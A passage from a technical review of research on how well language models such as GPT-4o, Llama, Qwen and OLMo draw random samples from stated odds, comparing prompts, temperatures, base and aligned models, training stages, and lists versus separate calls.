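We would expect a step if stating the odds pushed the logits of the options far apart. Jang and colleagues checked this by reading GPT-4o's logits for its two most likely answers, with and without the odds in the prompt. On the 70/30 choice, stating the odds widened the gap from 6.50 nats to 14.75, when it should have narrowed it to 0.85. The gap grew even more on the choice among five options, from zero without the odds to more than 16 nats when the prompt gave the first two options odds of 40% and 30%.

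So GPT-4o appears to use the odds as evidence about which answer is correct. This may be because, in ordinary text, someone who gives probabilities and asks for a single answer often wants the most likely outcome. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The gap also determines how high the temperature would have to be. At temperature $T$, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers whose logits differ by $\Delta$ is $e^{\Delta/T}$. Setting this ratio equal to the requested one, $q_1/q_2$, gives

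$$T = \frac{\Delta}{\ln(q_1/q_2)}.$$

For the 70/30 choice, this is 14.75/0.847, or about 17.4. The other targets would need different temperatures:

| Requested distribution | Gap between the top two answers (nats) | Temperature needed to correct their ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 3.75 | 7.3 |
| 70%, 30% | 14.75 | 17.4 |
| 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | more than 16 | more than 55 |
| 1 and 5 at 50% each | 9.21 | none |

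No finite temperature can produce the last target, because two equally likely answers need equal logits, and dividing a nonzero gap between logits by a finite number never makes it zero. Even without OpenAI's temperature limit of 2, a developer would have to choose a new temperature for every request and would need the model's logits to do it.

Open models have no such limit, so Gu and colleagues could try temperatures as high as 10. They asked for draws from a uniform distribution and a normal distribution (a bell curve). The results moved closer to the target as the temperature rose, but they still failed statistical tests at every setting. At higher temperatures, the models also often failed to put the number where the prompt asked for it, and they produced more numbers with extremely large absolute values.

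### Ten ways of asking

A different prompt might correct the probabilities even if the decoder can't. Jang and colleagues tried ten prompts on GPT-4o with five targets: a uniform choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, the 70/30 choice, and two uneven distributions over five options. Eight prompts asked for one draw per call. The other two asked for the whole distribution, either as a list of 20 example draws or as a table of probabilities, from which ordinary software then made 200 draws.

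| Prompt | Mean TV distance |
|---|---|
| Plain request for one draw | 0.52 |
| Reports the model's measured bias to it | 0.47 |
| The user apologises for unclear instructions and restates the odds | 0.48 |
| Describes the bias as that of "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Names the problem (mode collapse) and asks the model to counteract it | 0.52 |
| Shows 20 example draws in the right proportions | 0.50 |
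| Gives four reasoning steps to apply silently | 0.43 |
| Gives a sampling algorithm to write out | 0.48 |
| Asks for a list of 20 draws | 0.03 |
| Asks for the probabilities | 0.03 |

With 200 draws, a perfect sampler would have an average error of about 0.04 on these five targets, so the errors of the last two prompts are too small to distinguish from noise. Of the 40 errors for the single-draw prompts (eight prompts on five targets), only two were below 0.20. The silent reasoning steps reduced the error on the fair coin to 0.11, and naming the problem reduced it on the 70/30 choice to 0.125. But naming the problem increased the error on both uneven five-option targets.

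The reasoning prompt was a limited test because it told GPT-4o to apply the steps silently and reply with only the result, so the model had no written reasoning to build on. Gu and colleagues tested models that write out their reasoning, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-8B. These also failed, although their reasoning showed a good understanding of the requested distribution. Qwen3 did worse with reasoning switched off, answering 42 every time for a uniform draw from 1 to 100. So written reasoning can help somewhat, but not enough to make the draws accurate.

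Newer models also failed when the prompt stated the odds and explained why they mattered. In another test by Gu and colleagues, the model had to choose one of four servers to inspect. The prompt said that each should be equally likely, so that an attacker could not exploit the choice. Over 1,024 separate calls, Gemini 3 Flash inspected the server it chose least often only 3.4% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the figure was 0.1%.

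### Why an algorithm in the prompt doesn't help

The algorithm that Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o is a standard way to turn a uniform random number into a draw from any distribution. The model adds up the probabilities in order to give each option a range. For the 70/30 choice, A gets the range from 0 to 0.7 and B gets the range from 0.7 to 1. The model then writes down a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and answers with the option whose range contains $u$. If $u$ is uniform, the model answers A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3.

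GPT-4o's values of $u$ were far from uniform. On the 70/30 choice they averaged 0.46, with a standard deviation of only 0.06, and ranged from 0.23 to 0.65. About 60 of the 200 should have been above 0.7, but none were. The algorithm had replaced a biased draw between A and B with a biased draw of $u$, and because GPT-4o applied the rule correctly in every call, it always answered A.

Besides stating a biased $u$, the model usually gave an answer that did not follow from that $u$ on two of the targets. The answer matched the stated $u$ at least 97% of the time on the fair coin and one of the uneven targets, but in only 37.5% of calls on the uniform choice from 1 to 5 and only 20% on the other uneven target. Even if the model had always followed the rule on that last target, it would never have chosen the last three options, because they need a $u$ above 0.7 and $u$ again never went above 0.65.

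Gu and colleagues report that frontier models can convert supplied random numbers into samples from a requested distribution, although this can fail when the conversion is complicated. They conclude that the problem is generating the random numbers. This is compatible with Jang and colleagues' view that the problem is the model's probabilities and not a lack of randomness, since a model that generates biased random numbers is also assigning the wrong probabilities to them.

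### Whether the model knows the distribution

Jang and colleagues conclude from the ten prompts that GPT-4o knows the distribution and lacks only the ability to draw from it. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), whose remedy appears in a later section, starts from the same gap between knowing and drawing in coin flips and dice rolls. But the success of the last two prompts is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems, because a model told that A has 70% and B has 30% can fill in a table of probabilities by copying the two numbers. Copying them shows that the model can read the request, which the swap test had already shown.

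Writing a list of 20 draws takes a little more work, because the model has to turn 70% into 14 As and 6 Bs. The lists look much more like descriptions of the distribution than like random draws from it. For the uniform choice from 1 to 5, the ten lists together contained each number exactly 40 times, which a perfect sampler would do about once in 28,000 attempts. The order of the items was also nearly the same in every list. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) likewise found that samples from language models sometimes match the target more closely than samples from a true random sampler.

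The length of the list matters too. When Jang and colleagues asked for a list of one draw, the TV distance went back up to between 0.30 and 0.60, but lists of two draws already matched the fair coin exactly. Yang and Zhang's two-answer test suggests that the model can balance an earlier answer with the next one, but has nothing to balance when it gives the first. When "1" had a probability of 49%, the first answer was almost always "0" and the second was almost always "1". Just above 50%, the order reversed.

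A request tests a model's knowledge better if the model has to work out the odds. Yang and Zhang use an example from genetics. A short piece of genetic sequence, called a read, matches genes A and B equally well. So far, 1,000 other reads have matched only gene A and 1,500 only gene B. The model has to assign the new read to one gene so that the final totals reflect each gene's true activity as closely as possible. The best policy is to choose A 40% of the time, a number the prompt doesn't state.

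All five models correctly worked out the 40% in all 100 runs, but almost never chose A. When the counts were changed so that A should get more than half of the reads, they almost always chose it. The models had already written the correct probability in their replies when they answered, so a failure to work out or recall the odds cannot explain the result.

### A small model that cannot write out the distribution

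Arabi and colleagues found more mixed evidence. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model, on six families of distributions from statistics textbooks. For five of the families, it named the distribution and its parameters correctly for 90% to 100% of the targets, but its draws from those families had a median excess TV between 0.37 and 0.82.

Here, too, the prompt contained much of the answer. One version describes counting trials up to the first success, where each trial succeeds with probability 0.551, and the model must name the distribution and its parameter. The correct reply is "geometric, p=0.551". The model has to recognise the family, but it can copy the number from the prompt and doesn't have to calculate the probability of any outcome.

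Arabi and colleagues asked the model to list five outcomes and their probabilities for each of 100 target distributions from five less familiar families, and it did badly. With one published version of this prompt, the model gave every listed outcome a probability of zero for 46 targets and listed only impossible outcomes for 14 more. Among the usable lists, the median TV distance from the target was 0.71. The model's ordinary draws had a median excess TV of 0.59, so its descriptions were at least as wrong as its draws. Pooling ten lists for each target reduced the error only to 0.52.

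This task required more calculation than the GPT-4o experiment, where the model could copy its probabilities from the prompt. A typical target was the highest result from three four-sided dice. The prompt gave the formula $(x/4)^3 - ((x-1)/4)^3$, and the model had to compute the probabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 1/64, 7/64, 19/64 and 37/64. Asking for five outcomes also limited the score on targets with many possible outcomes. Even if the five probabilities are in the right proportions, the TV distance is at least the total probability of the outcomes left out.

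The other difference is size. Arabi and colleagues limit their conclusion to the 1.5-billion-parameter model because, they note, the researchers who introduced this kind of prompt tested it on much larger models and found that it helped more as models grew. Jang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could write lists within a TV of 0.10 of each of their five targets. Those targets stated the odds, however, so the result does not show whether a model of that size could calculate the dice probabilities. Giving the dice targets to GPT-4o would help separate the effect of size from that of calculation.

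Larger models were no better at drawing samples. Arabi and colleagues tested four other aligned models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on the same 100 targets. The models' median excess TVs ranged from 0.63 to 0.72, worse than the smallest model's 0.59.

The small model also fails differently from GPT-4o, which puts nearly all its probability on one permitted answer. The small model puts much of its probability on numbers that should almost never occur. On a set of the hardest Poisson targets (the Poisson is a common distribution for counts), its average draw was about a tenth of what it should have been, yet its draws were at least seven times as spread out as the target. A prompt or decoding setting that makes answers more varied could help GPT-4o and make the small model's draws worse.

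### Whether describing is just an easier task

Jang and colleagues accept that current aligned models describe a distribution more easily than they draw from it, and argue that users should therefore ask for descriptions. The two tasks also differ in how a model must spread its probability. A 70/30 choice has essentially one correct description, so a model can put nearly all its probability on that description and be right every time. To draw correctly, the model has to split its probability 70/30 between two answers. A tendency to concentrate probability on one answer therefore helps a model describe the distribution but keeps it from drawing correctly, which would produce the gap even if neither task were harder in general.

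A model's description of a distribution is useful when the model has to infer the odds, as when it predicts how a population will answer a survey question. A user who has already specified odds of 70% and 30% gains nothing from reading them back, and can pass them directly to a random-number generator.

*BehaviorBench* (2026) tested how well models describe distributions of human behaviour and how well they draw from them. Most general-purpose models described the human distribution more accurately than their repeated answers reproduced it. Models that were good at one task also tended to be good at the other, so drawing seems to depend partly on knowing the distribution. The main exceptions were models trained specifically on human behaviour. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second for its repeated answers and last for its descriptions, so describing is not the easier task for every model.

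## The same models before and after alignment training

Most of the models that failed to follow stated odds were aligned. The failure could come from alignment training or from pretraining, and comparing an aligned model with its base model is one way to find out. In all 15 of Ansari's pairs, the aligned model was further from uniform than its base model, but none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and the target was always uniform. Other experiments cover a larger model, uneven odds and the training stages between a base model and an aligned one.

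### One base model and four aligned versions

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares Meta's Llama-3.1 base model with four aligned versions of it, at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One is Meta's chat version, Llama-Instruct, whose post-training combines SFT, DPO and rejection sampling (generating several responses and keeping the best for training). The other three follow Tulu 3, a published post-training recipe. One is from the SFT stage, one is from the DPO stage, and one is from the full recipe, which also includes RL.

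West and Potts asked each model for a uniformly random integer from 0 to 10, in separate calls, until they had 1,500 usable answers. A perfect sampler would return each of the 11 integers about 136 times. The base models' chi-square values were well above a perfect sampler's, and the aligned models' values were roughly ten or more times higher than the base models'. Because chi-square squares the deviations, a tenfold increase means deviations about three times as large. Llama-Instruct was furthest from uniform and answered 7 most of the time. The SFT model was the closest to uniform of the aligned versions.

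The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, though by a much smaller margin. In Llama-3.1, post-training seems to have strengthened a bias already present after pretraining. This does not hold for every model family, since Ansari found that a base model's most frequent answer poorly predicted the aligned model's.

The 70-billion-parameter version was further from uniform than the 8-billion-parameter version in all five comparisons, including the one between the base models. West and Potts ran the larger models in a lower-precision number format to fit them on their hardware, so size was not the only difference between the two sets of models.

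They also checked whether the base models did better only because their probabilities are more spread out. For each 8-billion-parameter aligned model, they raised the temperature from 1 toward 3 until its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. All four aligned models remained further from uniform than the base model, and the higher temperature had moved much of the probability to tokens that were not valid answers. This confirms that temperature is a poor remedy. But the entropy was measured over the whole vocabulary, so the test doesn't show that the models would still differ if their probabilities over the 11 integers were equally spread out.

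The prompts could also explain the difference. Each aligned model received the request in its own chat format, while the base model received it as plain text. The request was sometimes reworded for the base model, because base models often don't respond well to direct commands.

### Stated odds in three model families

Jang and colleagues compared base and aligned models on prompts that stated the target probabilities. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the same five targets as in the test of ten prompts. Two of the targets are uneven distributions over five options, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first and 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 in the second. They made 200 separate calls to each model per target and ran the experiment twice with different random seeds.

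| Family | Mean TV, base | Mean TV, aligned | Second run, base | Second run, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.54 |

A model that always gave the most likely answer would average 0.54 on these targets, exactly what the aligned Qwen scored. The aligned Qwen also matches that strategy on each of the five targets, so it probably didn't vary its answers. A model that ignored the odds and chose evenly among the options would average 0.18, slightly better than any base model did in the first run.

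The base models are not good samplers either. All three missed both uneven five-option targets by at least 0.30. Their low average errors show that they spread their answers out, but are weak evidence that they follow the odds. Every comparison that uses a uniform target has this problem, because a model can do well without using the odds. The 70/30 choice gives a little more support. Choosing evenly would produce an error of 0.20, and the base models' errors were 0.15 for Llama, 0.08 for Qwen and 0.03 for Mistral.

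The aligned Llama had a lower error than its base model on the 70/30 choice (0.02, compared with 0.15). The base model must have given A either 55% or 85% of the time. If it was 55%, a moderate amount of extra concentration on A would have moved the model toward the correct 70%, and the improvement would have the same cause as the failures on other targets. The two models had similar errors on the first uneven target (0.35 for the aligned model and 0.33 for the base). The aligned model's higher average error comes from the other three targets, especially the fair coin, where the error rose from 0.05 to 0.41.

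Aligned models can also fail in ways other than concentration. The aligned Mistral missed the first uneven target by 0.73, while a model that answered only 1 or 5, the two likely options, could miss it by at most 0.60. The aligned Mistral must therefore often have given answers that the prompt described as unlikely or impossible.

The aligned Llama could still write accurate lists of draws for these targets. The base model's lists were slightly worse on average, with errors of up to 0.17, so post-training improved Llama's lists but made its single draws worse.

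### Following the change through training

Every intermediate version of OLMo-2 is public, so Jang and colleagues could test all four versions on the same five target distributions and see at which stage of training the error grows.

| Version | Mean TV | Change from the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.236 | |
| After SFT | 0.321 | +0.085 |
| After DPO | 0.411 | +0.090 |
| After RLVR | 0.442 | +0.031 |

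The error increased at every stage, and a second run ranked the versions the same way. But each stage starts from the model that the previous one produced, so the increases do not measure how harmful each method is by itself. RLVR may have added little error because it is less harmful, or because SFT and DPO had already caused most of the harm.

Jang and colleagues also tested whether any additional training would make the model worse at sampling. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, which starts from the same base model as the aligned Qwen2.5 but continues pretraining on trillions of tokens, without instruction tuning. Its mean error was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the aligned one. More training by itself therefore did not visibly worsen sampling. The apparent improvement over the base model is small enough to be noise, since the base model's own average varied by about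 0.02 between runs.

A third experiment changed the amount of post-training continuously. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and subtracting the base model's weights from the aligned model's gives the total update that post-training made. Jang and colleagues multiplied this update by a factor $\alpha$ and added it back to the base model:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

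With $\alpha = 0$ the result is the base model, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the released model. At 0.5 every weight has moved half the distance between the two, and at 1.25 it has moved a quarter further than the released model. This requires no further training. Jang and colleagues did this for the SFT version of OLMo-2 and for the aligned Qwen2.5. Besides the sampling error, they recorded the probability each model assigned to its most likely answer, averaged over the five targets.

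| $\alpha$ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 SFT, mean TV | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| OLMo-2 SFT, top answer's probability | 0.395 | 0.404 | 0.431 | 0.456 | 0.477 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5 aligned, mean TV | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5 aligned, top answer's probability | 0.588 | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.702 | 0.849 | 0.947 |

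The error and the probability of the top answer both grew with the size of the update, apart from a negligible dip for OLMo-2 at 0.25. Extending the update past the released model increased both further.

On these targets, a perfect sampler would give its top answer an average probability of 0.46. The aligned Qwen gave its top answer 0.849. The SFT version of OLMo-2 was close to ideal, at 0.477, but still had a mean error of 0.317, so it must have been too concentrated on some targets and too spread out on others, or have favoured the wrong options.

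In the comparison of the three families, the base models saw three worked examples before the question, while the aligned models saw only the question, in their chat format, so the prompts could have caused some of the difference in error. In the weight-scaling experiment, every model saw the worked examples. The SFT version of OLMo-2 had almost the same error with either prompt (0.317 and 0.321). The aligned Qwen had a lower error with the worked examples (0.459) than in its chat format (0.540), so the prompt may account for about a quarter of the gap between the base and aligned Qwen, and the rest has to come from the weights.

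### Newer reasoning models

Qwen3-8B and OLMo3-7B-Think are more recent models whose post-training teaches them to write out their reasoning before they answer. Gu and colleagues asked them for a uniform draw from the digits 0 to 9 and read the probabilities of the first token. They turned the reasoning off because it may already determine the digit, and the probabilities after it would then show only that the model repeats that digit.

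The base models of OLMo3-7B-Think and Qwen3-8B both assigned every digit a probability between 5% and 14%. After alignment training, OLMo3 assigned 69% to the digit 3 and 15% to the digit 7, and Qwen3 put 97% of its probability on two digits. The TV distance from uniform rose from 0.11 to 0.65 for OLMo3 and from 0.12 to 0.77 for Qwen3.

Gu and colleagues conclude that post-training may substantially amplify the failure. The test used only a uniform target and turned off the reasoning these models normally do before answering, so the size of the effect could differ in ordinary use. But they also found biased answers with reasoning on.

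Gu and colleagues and Jang and colleagues compared only pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The only much larger pair is West and Potts's 70-billion-parameter Llama. The developers of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini do not release the base versions, so nobody outside those companies can run the comparison.

### How rewards could concentrate the answers

Jang and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that the cause is training that rewards single answers. The earlier example of a scorer that slightly prefers heads can be made exact. If a model answers "heads" with probability $p$, and the scorer gives a reward of $r_H$ to heads and $r_T$ to tails, the model's average reward is

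$$R(p) = p\,r_H + (1-p)\,r_T = r_T + p\,(r_H - r_T).$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so if the two rewards differ, the maximum is at 0 or 1. If they are equal, every value of $p$ earns the same. The reward never favours 0.7 over all other values, even when the user has asked for it.

The penalty for drifting from the earlier model is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, multiplied by a coefficient $\beta$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the distribution that maximises the reward minus this penalty. Each answer's original probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. For a coin that the earlier model lands on heads with probability $p_0$, the best new probability $p^*$ satisfies

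$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{r_H - r_T}{\beta}.$$

The difference in reward, divided by $\beta$, adds to the gap between the logits. Suppose the earlier model gave heads the correct 70%, a gap of 0.85 nats, and the reward for heads is 0.1 higher than for tails. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap grows by 1 nat and heads rises to 86%. With $\beta = 0.01$, it grows by 10 nats, and the model answers tails about twice in 100,000 flips. Heads stays at 70% only when the rewards are equal, in which case the model keeps its earlier probability whether or not it was correct.

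This also explains why two papers can seem to disagree about the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that every answer keeps some probability if the earlier model gave it some, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, the concentration of a model's output on one or a few answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the probability stays above zero. If the probability of tails were 0.00002, the guarantee would hold, yet someone who asked for tails 30% of the time would almost always see heads.

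DPO has no separate scorer, but its preference pairs have a similar limitation because they don't indicate how often each response should appear.

The explanation is incomplete without a reason the scorer would rate one side of a coin higher than the other. The ratings may slightly favour one side, or the model could carry over a habit from other tasks. Most questions in post-training have better and worse answers, and a model that learns to commit to the best one could treat "A with 70%, B with 30%" as a question whose best answer is A. GPT-4o's behaviour fits a carried-over habit, because stating the odds widened the gap between its logits.

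Ratings can also favour conventional answers over unusual ones where there is no correct answer. In a small set of four contests between poems by three of the 70-billion-parameter models, West and Potts found that people's preferences correlated with how pleasant they found a poem (average rank correlation 0.34) but not with how original they found it (−0.08). The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests but the preferred poem in only one. Training on such preferences would push a model toward pleasant poems, though these results don't show that it would make the model repeat a number.

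### Concentration without a reward

Mistral's results suggest that a model can lose sampling fidelity without a reward stage, which would mean that rewards are not the whole cause. According to Jang and colleagues, public descriptions of its aligned version mention SFT but no RLHF, yet its mean error rose by 0.26 after alignment. Llama's rose by 0.15, even though Llama did go through RLHF, but the two families differ in too many ways for this to show that SFT is the more harmful method.

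Two other models show the same effect as Mistral. OLMo-2's error rose from 0.236 to 0.321 after SFT, before any preference or reward training, and West and Potts's SFT version of Llama was also much further from uniform than its base model. Reward training may still add to the damage, since OLMo-2's error rose further in the stages after SFT, and the SFT version of Llama was the least biased of the four aligned versions.

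SFT uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, and the Qwen2.5-Coder result suggests that continuing with this loss does not in itself harm sampling. The training examples are a more likely cause. If most example responses to requests for a random number say 7, a model that minimises its loss will learn to say 7, and the loss does not compare its answers with the odds in the request. This may be why SFT can preserve confidence calibration, as Nakkiran and colleagues found in a Mistral-7B lineage, and still harm sampling.

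*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the training examples matter. It follows two versions of a model, Think and Instruct, through SFT, DPO and RL, and measures how varied their responses are on 15 tasks. SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the Think version but only 38% in the Instruct version. The paper attributes the larger loss to the similarity of the Think examples, which came from two teacher models. The Instruct version's largest loss came during DPO. On a set of school mathematics problems, RL then removed another 37% of the original diversity by concentrating the model on the most common correct approach.

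Diversity is a different property from sampling fidelity. A model can write varied essays and still always answer 7 when asked for a random number. But the result shows that the same sequence of training methods can reduce diversity at different stages, depending on the data, so the OLMo-2 figures may not apply to other models.

Teacher models also make it harder to separate the effects of SFT from those of reward training. If an aligned model wrote the examples, SFT could pass on a concentration that came from that model's reward training, so a model that never had a reward stage could still show the effects of one. Distinguishing the causes would require training copies of one base model with SFT, DPO or RL alone, using examples of known origin, and then measuring each copy on the same stated odds.

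## A thousand draws in one reply and a thousand separate calls

The differences between base and aligned models were measured almost entirely with separate calls. Asking for a list of draws in one reply can give very different results. GPT-4o's draws had a TV distance of about 0.5 from the stated odds when it gave one draw per call, but only 0.03 when it wrote 20 draws in one reply. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) compared the two methods on a larger scale in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*. They asked 11 models for 1,000 draws from each of 15 distributions, first in one reply and then in 1,000 separate calls, all at a temperature of 1.

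### Eleven models and fifteen distributions

Zhao and colleagues scored each set of draws as a pass or a fail at a significance level of 0.01, which a perfect sampler would pass 99% of the time. They used a chi-square test for the three distributions over whole numbers and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test for the 12 continuous ones. The KS test compares the model's draws with 1,000 draws from ordinary software. It computes the share of each set at or below every value $x$ and finds the largest gap between the two shares. With 1,000 draws in each set, a model passes if that gap is below about 7 percentage points.

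They also measured the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance the model's draws would have to move along the number line to match the target. It suits continuous numbers better than TV distance because it counts 0.49 and 0.50 as nearly the same, whereas TV distance counts them as completely different. The table gives its average over the three simplest targets: a uniform number between 0 and 1, a standard normal distribution, and a weighted coin that gives 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise.

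| Model | Passes out of 15, lists | Passes out of 15, separate calls | Mean distance on simple targets, lists | Mean distance on simple targets, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
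| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.36 |

When asked for a thousand draws in one reply, the median model passed for one of the 15 distributions (7%), and the best model passed for six (40%). With a separate call for each draw, only Llama 4 Scout passed for any distribution, the weighted coin, and the other ten models passed for none. Five of those ten had a distance of 0.32 on that coin, which is about what a model would get by answering 1 every time.

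The failures with separate calls were large. For a uniform number between 0 and 1, a perfect sampler's distance would average about 0.01, and a model that always answered 0.5 would have a distance of 0.25. The lists that passed had distances of 0.03 or less. With separate calls, no model had a distance below 0.15, and three were above 0.25.

The advantage of lists depends on the distribution. Zhao and colleagues sorted the 15 distributions into three tiers of complexity and put the three simple ones in the first tier.

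| Tier | Lists that passed | Sets of separate calls that passed | Models whose lists had the smaller mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 simple distributions | 11 of 33 | 1 of 33 | 11 of 11 |
| 4 with bounded or whole-number outcomes, or only positive ones | 1 of 44 | 0 of 44 | 11 of 11 |
| 8 with heavy tails or more complicated shapes | 6 of 88 | 0 of 88 | 6 of 11 |

They conclude that fidelity falls steadily as distributions become more complex. The simple tier is clearly the easiest, but lists passed slightly more often in the third tier (7%) than in the second (2%). The average distance rises from tier to tier, but it is measured in the units of the draws, so wider distributions tend to produce larger distances. The third tier also includes the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. The theoretical Wasserstein distance to it is infinite, so any distance measured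 from a finite sample depends heavily on a few extreme draws.

Decoding settings affected the lists much more than the separate calls. GPT-4o's lists passed for none of the distributions at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.5, for six at 1, and for four at 1.2. Three of the lists at 1.2 were unreadable even after five attempts. Lowering top-p from 1 to 0.95 reduced the six passes to two. Gemma 3's lists did best at 1.2, with four passes. Some of this variation could be chance, since each result comes from one list. With separate calls, the only pass by either model at any of these settings was GPT-4o's for the Cauchy distribution at a temperature of 1.2.

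The two methods also used different prompts. The list prompt gave detailed instructions, such as to distribute the numbers randomly across the range, while the prompt for separate calls was two short sentences. The difference in wording probably explains little of the gap, because Jang and colleagues tried eight prompts for single draws and none brought GPT-4o's average error below 0.43.

### A fixed bias and a changing one

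More draws can't fix the result of separate calls. Each call has the same outcome distribution, so the observed frequencies settle on that distribution and not on the target. Zhao and colleagues write the expected error after $N$ separate calls as

$$\mathcal{E}(N) = \Delta + O(N^{-1/2}),$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the model's outcome distribution and the target, and the second term is the sampling noise. If a model answers "heads" 85% of the time when the target is 50%, a million calls will only measure the 35-point error more precisely.

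In a list, a model that has written too many heads can switch to tails, so the error can shrink faster than noise alone would allow. It can also grow again later. Zhao and colleagues separate these two effects by starting from the error at the shortest length they tested, $N_0$:

$$\mathcal{E}(N) = \mathcal{E}(N_0) - \mathrm{Corr}(N) + \mathrm{Drift}(N).$$

The correction, $\mathrm{Corr}(N)$, is the starting error minus the lowest error at any length up to $N$. The drift, $\mathrm{Drift}(N)$, is the error at $N$ minus that lowest error. If the error starts at 0.30 at 50 draws, falls to 0.10 at 500 and rises to 0.18 at 2,000, then at 2,000 draws the correction is 0.20 and the drift is 0.08. The starting error minus the correction plus the drift equals the current error, 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.18.

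The equation holds for any series of numbers, so it describes a pattern without explaining it. Even a perfect sampler would show some "correction", because its random error shrinks as the list grows. Drift is more informative, since a perfect sampler's error does not tend to rise.

To look for drift, Zhao and colleagues varied the number of draws from 50 to 2,000 for two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, and two targets, the normal distribution and the weighted coin. The error of the lists fell at first, then rose steadily beyond about 1,000 draws, possibly because balancing a list requires keeping count of what is already in it. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* found that models lose track of frequencies as the number of samples in the prompt grows, and that performance fell by more than 60% as the context became longer. The experimenters supplied those samples, so the finding is only indirect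 evidence about drift within a model's own reply.

Zhao and colleagues report that the error of the separate calls also drifted upward with $N$, and they treat this as part of the same problem. But under their own formula, the expected error of independent calls can't rise as $N$ grows. The empirical distribution of $N$ draws is the average of the empirical distributions of its subsets of $N-1$ draws, and the Wasserstein distance from an average to the target is never larger than the average of the distances. The increase must come from noise or from something that changed between calls, such as a model update by the provider. The shrinking p-values they report for separate calls aren't evidence of drift either, because any fixed bias produces smaller p-values as the sample grows.

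### Letting a model see its earlier answers

If lists do better because the model can see its earlier draws, showing it those draws in another way should also help. *B-score* tested this by asking eight models the same question 30 times in separate conversations and 30 times in a single conversation. It used 36 questions, which asked for a random choice, a preference, an easy fact and a hard fact on each of nine topics. It shuffled the options each time and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

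*B-score* found that GPT-4o, when asked for a random digit in separate conversations, gave 7 in 70% of them, 4 in 25%, and 5 or 6 in the rest. In a single conversation, it gave each of the ten digits about 10% of the time. Across all the random-choice questions, the share of GPT-4o's favourite answer fell from 77% in separate conversations to 29% in a single one, close to the 25% that most of these questions call for. An answer's B-score is this drop in its frequency. For the favourite answer to a random-choice question, it averaged +0.41 over the eight models and ranged from +0.29 to +0.49.

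*B-score* interprets the drop as the model correcting its own bias, and adds that GPT-4o can write a list of 100 digits that closely follows a uniform or bell-shaped distribution. But the share of GPT-4o's most common answer also fell from 89% to 68% on the preference questions, which did not call for variety. A model may take a repeated question as a hint that the user wants a different answer. Some of the improvement on random choices could come from this tendency rather than from an attempt to match a uniform distribution. The tendency has limits, since the models kept giving the same correct answer to the easy questions.

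*B-score* recommends asking each question two or three times per answer option, because the average score barely changed between 10 and 30 repetitions. That average covers many questions, models and runs, and a score for a single question is much noisier. For a question with two options, the advice yields only four to six answers in each setting.

Gu and colleagues tried a method between separate calls and lists, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro gave one digit from 0 to 9 per call but had earlier draws in its prompt. When the prompt included all the earlier draws, the frequencies were close to uniform. When it included only the most recent draw, they remained strongly biased, which suggests that a model needs most of its history to balance the counts. Including all the earlier draws did not work well for a normal distribution.

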